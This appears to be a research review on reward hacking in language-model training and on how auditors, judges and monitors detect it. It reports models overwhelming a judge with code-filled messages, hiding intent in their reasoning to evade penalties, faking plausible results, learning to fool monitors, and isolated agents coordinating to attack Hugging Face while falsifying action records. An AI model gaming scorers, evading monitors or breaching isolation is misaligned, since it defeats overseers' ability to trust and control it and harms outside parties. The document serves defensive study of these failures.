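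This review covers every exploit that earns reward when scoring is pass/fail, but it would miss exploits with mid-range scores if scoring gave partial credit.

An ordinary failure normally also earns zero, and in Li and colleagues' experiment, exploits remained common unless caught ones scored lower than failures. Beam's training may have had less of this problem because the team removed many exploitable tasks beforehand. For tasks in a command-line terminal, it had an adversarial agent try to earn full reward with a wrong or incomplete solution, and dropped every task where the agent succeeded. In describing the review, the team doesn't say how many passes it rejected, so outsiders can't tell how much difference either measure made.

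Models can exploit a reward without attacking the scorer. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models in training earned rewards by copying solutions that the developers had left in the environment. The developers then removed those solutions. The copied code could be correct, so a judge that examined only the submission might have no reason to reject it.

### A judge that accepted meaningless messages

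The developers of Gaia2, a benchmark of tasks on a simulated phone, found an exploit that was much easier to recognise. They trained an agent with a verifier that used a language model to judge the content of messages. In the search tasks, the agent only had to send the user a correct answer, but it learned to send messages filled with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the judge and passed. One message contained no meaningful information. Adding a check on message style stopped the exploit in later experiments.

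The score was an ordinary pass, but anyone who read the message would have seen the problem.

The developers also compared the verifier with human labels on 450 runs and found that 99% of the runs it accepted were real successes. Those runs came from agents attempting the benchmark, none of which had been trained against this verifier, so this result can't rule out another exploit that training would discover.

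### Learning to look ordinary

An exploit can become harder to recognise without any change in its score. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, published in 2025 by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a model that learned to pass coding tests without doing the work and often stated this plan in its written reasoning. When the researchers strongly penalised such reasoning during training, the model learned to hide its intent and continued to exploit the tests.

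Another 2025 paper, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, used coding tasks from Anthropic's training. A model that learned to exploit these tasks also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. The researchers had taught the model about the exploits beforehand, so the experiment can't show how often such behaviour would arise without that help. The results suggest that an agent trained to maximize reward may acquire other aims, and so might not always seek the highest score.

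One reported case comes closer to deliberate moderation. According to an automated summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), an Anthropic system card, the safety document that accompanies a model, describes an agent that cheated and then widened a confidence interval so that its answer would "look plausible". The agent apparently gave up some precision to avoid suspicion, but the summary doesn't report whether this lowered its score.

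### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, during an evaluation of their hacking ability. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way.

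Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers. They could have submitted these at once, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, so they looked for a way to make a pass appear legitimate. This search led to the attack. METR found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand the scorer, and only secondarily to steal answer keys.

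As METR understands it, OpenAI hadn't implemented the check the agents expected, so the answers alone would have passed. Expecting a review changed the agents' behaviour, as it did for the agent that chose a score of 0.58. These agents tried to pass with a supporting record that also looked honest, since the tasks were pass/fail and didn't allow a middling score.

About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained falsified records of the agents' actions. The cases METR noticed were small tests, though it couldn't rule out more sophisticated ones. In these cases, the agents' stated reason for tampering was to fool the automated scorer, not people. By 13 July, the end of the period under investigation, the agents hadn't found a general way to fool the scorer.

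METR had unusually good access, but its evidence was still limited. OpenAI set the dates and could redact non-public information, although METR reports no important redactions beyond those it disclosed. The investigators spent six days on site, relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and couldn't run the main model involved. They studied only agents that had used the message board, out of the tens of thousands OpenAI launched, so the 7% figure can't be applied to all the agents. None of the investigation's seven questions concerned the distribution of the agents' scores.

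### Missing score data

Most of the other findings come from developers, who decide what to investigate and publish. A developer that reports many exploits may have a worse model or may have looked harder. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and training data.

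A count of incidents can't show how common exploitation is without the number of runs. According to the automated summary of METR's risk report, cheating occurred in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more. This rate is more useful than a count, but it gives no information about scores among the successful runs.

Readers can tell where exploits occur in a graded score distribution only if the developer publishes how many outputs it audited in each score band, as well as how many exploits it found. Suppose a team audits every output with a score above 0.9 but only a random 1% of the rest, and finds ten exploits in the top group and two elsewhere. Most of the exploits found are in the top group, but the two from the 1% sample imply about 200 among the lower-scoring outputs. That estimate is very uncertain because it rests on two cases, but it reverses the apparent pattern.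 Developers rarely publish the sampling rates needed for this correction.

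## Studies of detection: what reading the highest-scoring outputs finds and misses

Suppose a model has produced 10,000 outputs, 200 of which are exploits, and an expert has time to read 100 of the outputs. The table shows the expected number of exploits found under four review rules. In the last column, a second judge flags 60% of exploits and 5% of honest outputs, and the expert reads 100 of the flagged outputs at random.

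| Where the 200 exploits score | Top 100 | Random 100 | Top 50 and random 50 | 100 flagged by a second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They fill the top 2% | 100 | 2 | 51 | 20 |
| In the middle fifth | 0 | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| Tied with 5,800 honest passes | 3 | 2 | 3 | 29 |

With tied scores, "the top 100" can only mean 100 passes picked at random, and the second judge checks only the passes.

Random reading finds few exploits, but it finds at least one 87% of the time, and one example may be enough to start a search for others like it. Random reading is much less effective when exploits are rare. If there were only 20 and they had the highest scores, reading the top 100 outputs would find them all, while reading 100 at random would miss them all 82% of the time. If those 20 were among 6,000 passes, reading 100 of the passes at random would miss them all about 71% of the time. Someone would have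 to read about 830 passes to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Random audits of accepted answers work better when exploits are common. Moya and colleagues corrected their model's training by auditing a random quarter of its accepted answers, but they had first trained the model on equal shares of exploits and correct answers.

Finding no exploits also means different things depending on how the outputs were selected. If 100 random passes are all honest, the hacked share is probably below 3%, which still allows about 180 exploits among 6,000 passes. An expert who finds that the 100 highest-scoring outputs are all honest has learned almost nothing about the other 9,900. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) separates what the audited labels prove from what random sampling supports. Finding 100 honest passes out of 6,000 proves only that at least 1.7% of the passes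 are honest, and the 3% limit depends on having chosen them at random.

### No direct comparison of the four rules

No published study appears to have compared top-score, random, stratified and disagreement-based review on the same set of outputs with known exploits. The closest is *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026), which compares several orders for reviewing the individual actions of coding agents.

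Hodoscope summarises each action, places similar actions close together on a map, and looks for regions where one group of runs has many more actions than the others. The groups can be different models on one benchmark, or one model on different tasks. The table shows the average number of actions a reviewer would read, up to and including the first confirmed exploit.

| Review order | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
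|---|---|---|---|
| Actions typical of one group first | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |
| Most varied actions first | 11 | 149 | 40 |

Comparing groups reduced the work by a factor of 6 to 23, while looking for variety alone was worse than reading at random. The method also exposed a previously unknown flaw in Commit0, a benchmark where agents rewrite code deleted from a software project. The original code was still in the project's version history, and MiniMax-M2.5 often copied it. After the maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50% to 18.8%.

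Hodoscope needs a comparison group that uses the exploit less. If every model copied the code equally often, the copying wouldn't stand out. The study also didn't test reading the highest-scoring outputs, which would have worked well on ImpossibleBench because every pass there violates the specification.

Stratified sampling, which takes some outputs from each part of the score range, is already used for other purposes. *EvoCowork* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, checked its automatic judges against human readers on 240 of 1,440 outputs. It divided the scores into four bands, sampled from every band that contained outputs, and did not show readers the scores. Stratified sampling guarantees some coverage of middling scores but doesn't make exploits there much easier to find. In the opening example, reading 20 outputs from each fifth of the ranking would find about two exploits in the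 middle fifth, the same as random reading.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculates that stratification can reduce the number of human reviews needed to estimate average ratings by up to 12.9%. Reaching that figure requires a model judge that predicts human ratings well in one group of outputs and badly in another.

In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026), reviewers read every output that an automatic scorer had marked as an exact match, plus a random 20 of the 61 to 64 outputs per model that no matcher had flagged. Each of those 20 counts about three times in the final estimate. This design concentrates effort on the likely cases and still measures what the scorer missed.

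*When Models Disagree* (2026) directs human readers to public comments that several models classify differently, but it doesn't involve reward hacking. In the opening example, a second judge finds 20 exploits, whether they score at the top or in the middle. But it accepts 80 exploits that the first judge also accepted, and reading flagged outputs will not reveal those. A different kind of check might catch some of them, though Gabor and colleagues found that held-out tests added little to a model judge.

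### Comparing how often a feature appears

Reading more of the top-scoring outputs doesn't solve the problem when a rewarded feature has shifted the whole distribution. In the earlier example, 62% of the top 1% had the feature, but the expert can't tell much from that figure without knowing that only 30% of all outputs had it. Once nearly every output has the feature, the expert has to compare current outputs with those from earlier in training.

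Automatic detectors also seem to benefit from comparison. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, gave language models 517 records of coding sessions, about half of which contained a reward hack. GPT-5.2 scored 45% when it judged each session alone and 63% when it judged sessions in groups. The score is an average of F1, which combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of real cases found. Detection improved when more of the sessions in a group were honest.

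A language model wrote these sessions on request and human engineers checked them, so the hacks may differ from those that training produces. The result still suggests showing a detector ordinary work alongside the suspicious cases, and the highest-scoring outputs alone may not include both.

### An agent that reads training logs

The CHERRL experiments, which planted known biases in a judge, also tested whether an agent could find out when hacking began. Wang and colleagues gave the agent the prompts, outputs, rubrics and combined scores from each training step, but not the clean scores or the planted bonus. The agent could read samples, run its own calculations and keep notes on its hypotheses.

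They compared it with Claude Code, a general coding agent, and with a simple monitor that judged three outputs at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. Each error below is the distance from the reference onset, summed over the runs where the detector raised an alert.

| Detector | Runs with an alert | Total error (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Log-reading agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 6 of 6 | 120 |
| Log-reading agent, Qwen3.5-397B | 6 of 6 | 167 |
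| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 6 of 6 | 198 |
| Claude Code with three Claude models | 6 of 6 | 269 to 420 |
| Simple monitor without scores | 3 of 6 | 217 |
| Simple monitor with scores | 3 of 6 | 300 |

The best agent's estimate of the onset was off by an average of 20 steps. Most of its error came from the planted layout, which spread so gradually that the reference onset was uncertain by 142 steps. The simple monitor didn't detect more runs when it was given the scores, and it missed all three runs on health questions with or without them.

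Wang and colleagues call the successful search strategy "bracket-and-shrink". In one run on health questions, the agent first sampled outputs from early, middle and late in training and noticed that many later answers ended with a phrase containing "feel free". It counted the phrase at a few widely spaced steps to find where its use was rising, then checked the steps in that range closely. It reported an onset at step 91, which matched the reference exactly.

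In a failed run with a different model, the agent skipped the middle part of the search. It compared the first and last steps and correctly concluded that the model was hacking, but it reported the final step, 631, where the exploit was most obvious, as the onset. The reference onset was step 116. Limiting the number of tool calls also often led to alerts close to the end of training.

The researchers therefore advise human auditors to form a hypothesis from the latest high-scoring outputs, count the suspected feature at several points in training, and then closely read outputs from around the time the count rises.

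All six runs in the test contained a planted exploit, so the test doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm in a clean run. The agent could also date an exploit accurately and still misdiagnose it. In the run with planted self-praise on health questions, the agent using the larger Qwen model got the date wrong by only one step but described the exploit as a formatting template, which would have led a developer to try to fix the wrong thing.

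### High reward for little reasoning

The effort a model needs to reach an answer can separate exploits from honest answers with the same score. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) assume that a model exploits a flaw when doing so is easier than solving the task. The length of the written reasoning doesn't show how much effort the model needed, because it can write a long and plausible argument for an answer it has copied.

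The method cuts the reasoning off at several points, forces the model to answer immediately, and measures the average reward at each point. It then computes the area under the curve of reward against the share of reasoning used. The area is about 0.9 if the model can earn the reward after 10% of its reasoning, and about 0.2 if it needs 80%. The method treats an answer as suspicious if its area is above the average for the model before training.

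The researchers tested this on maths and coding tasks with planted flaws. In one maths task, the prompt included the correct answer disguised as a problem number. In another, the verifier accepted any negative number. They labelled the exploits by changing or removing the flaw and checking whether the answer still succeeded.

For a 3-billion-parameter model trained with hints in the prompts, F1 came close to 1.0 on maths, compared with about 0.7 for a much larger model that read the reasoning. On code, F1 was about 0.6, compared with less than 0.1 for the larger model. In the main comparison, every answer had earned the full reward, so sorting by score could not have separated them.

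The method can also help identify an unknown flaw. When only about a quarter of the maths problems contained a hint, the researchers grouped the answers by effort and asked a language model to compare the groups. It identified the problem numbers as the source of the answers. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) also groups answers, but by the gradients they produce in the model. A reviewer then inspects a few examples from each group.

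A model may show low effort without exploiting anything, because the problem is easy or because it guessed the answer to a multiple-choice question. If the model was already exploiting the flaw before training, the threshold will be too high. The approach also misses exploits that take a lot of work, such as the agents' attack on Hugging Face. If developers penalised low effort during training, the researchers expect the model would learn to reach the exploit only at the end of its reasoning.

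### Monitors that the model learns to evade

A monitor used during training can check every output, so nobody has to choose which ones to read. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested such monitors with Qwen3-4B on three tasks. The model could pass coding problems by replacing the test function, earn partial reward for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, or fill biographies with invented facts. Most settings had ten training runs.

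One type of monitor was a language-model judge, and the other was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. When the researchers simply subtracted a penalty for each flagged output in the coding task, most runs still ended in reward hacking.

Accuracy before training was a poor guide to whether a monitor would work. Simulated monitors that made random mistakes 10% or 30% of the time did at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. The model can learn to exploit a real monitor's mistakes because they follow a pattern, but it can't learn to exploit random ones.

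A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a judge catches 90% of plain exploits but only 20% of those with a reassuring explanation. If 5% of exploits have such an explanation, the judge catches about 87% of all exploits. If training raises that share to 95%, the same judge catches about 24%.

The researchers found a shift in this direction, with explanations after the code appearing in 5% of exploits without a monitor and 29% with the judge. However, individual features of this kind correlated only very weakly with the judge's mistakes, so no single feature accounts for them.

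The evasion also lowered the accuracy of judges not used in training. In three runs, accuracy fell by 43% for the judge used in training and by 30–34% for three other judges. This is a serious problem for review that relies on disagreement between judges, because a second judge may accept the same disguised exploits as the first.

Stronger penalties suppressed hacking more but also increased the model's incentive to evade the monitor. With the strongest penalty, which scaled with the monitor's score, 40% of runs collapsed into producing almost only incorrect answers. Dropping outputs flagged by the probe from training stopped the model from changing its internal activations to evade the probe, though it could still use exploits the probe had never detected. Dropping outputs flagged by the judge brought no benefit.

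Easier problems also reduced hacking. Without any monitor, all runs on the hard coding problems ended in hacking, compared with 60% of runs on the easy ones. A model that often solves problems without hacking has less reward to gain from an exploit.

Wong and colleagues then combined a more capable judge, a lower threshold for flagging and easier problems. The combination reduced sycophancy in the medical task to the level of a model trained without the flaw, and it fully suppressed the rise in invented facts. A probe reduced invented facts by only nine percentage points. It caught 68% of the bad examples in its own training data but about 30% of those that emerged during reinforcement learning.

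These results come from one small model that answered without written reasoning, and the researchers knew what each exploit looked like. Because a penalty lowers the scores of exploits the monitor detects, any exploits left at the top are mostly ones it misses. A person reading those outputs therefore needs to look for things the monitor wasn't checking.

### The case for reading the top scores

The strongest reason to read the highest-scoring outputs is that training reinforces them most, so an error there can matter more than a much more common error elsewhere. The next table tests this argument for exploits that start as 2% of outputs. It assumes that scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and that the trained model is optimal under a KL penalty β.

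| Initial position of the exploits | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 2% | 6% | 15% | 48% |
| Spread over ranks 0.6 to 0.8 | 2.3% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| Spread over ranks 0.4 to 0.6 | 1.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |

Under strong optimization pressure, exploits with the highest scores grow to nearly half of all outputs, while those with middling scores almost disappear, so an expert who missed the middle group before training would usually have lost little.

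The argument is weaker for training methods such as GRPO, which compare each answer with others to the same prompt. Suppose seven of eight programs crash and score 0.2, while the eighth exploits partial credit and scores 0.6. Its advantage is about 2.5. On an easier prompt, where seven of eight programs pass legitimately and the other scores zero, each pass scores 1 but has an advantage of 0.35. Training reinforces the exploit about seven times as strongly as each legitimate pass. An expert who sorted all the outputs by score would read the legitimate passes first, whereas sorting by advantage would put the exploit ahead of them.

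An exploit can also spread without an exceptional score, as the robot's wrong-drawer attempts showed. Small errors that affect most outputs can have a large total effect.

For these reasons, an expert with 100 reviews might spend half on the most strongly reinforced outputs and half on a random sample. When the exploits fill the top 2% of scores, as in the opening example, this split finds 51 of them, while reading only the top 100 outputs finds 100. This loss matters little because the fifty-first example of the same exploit rarely adds anything new.
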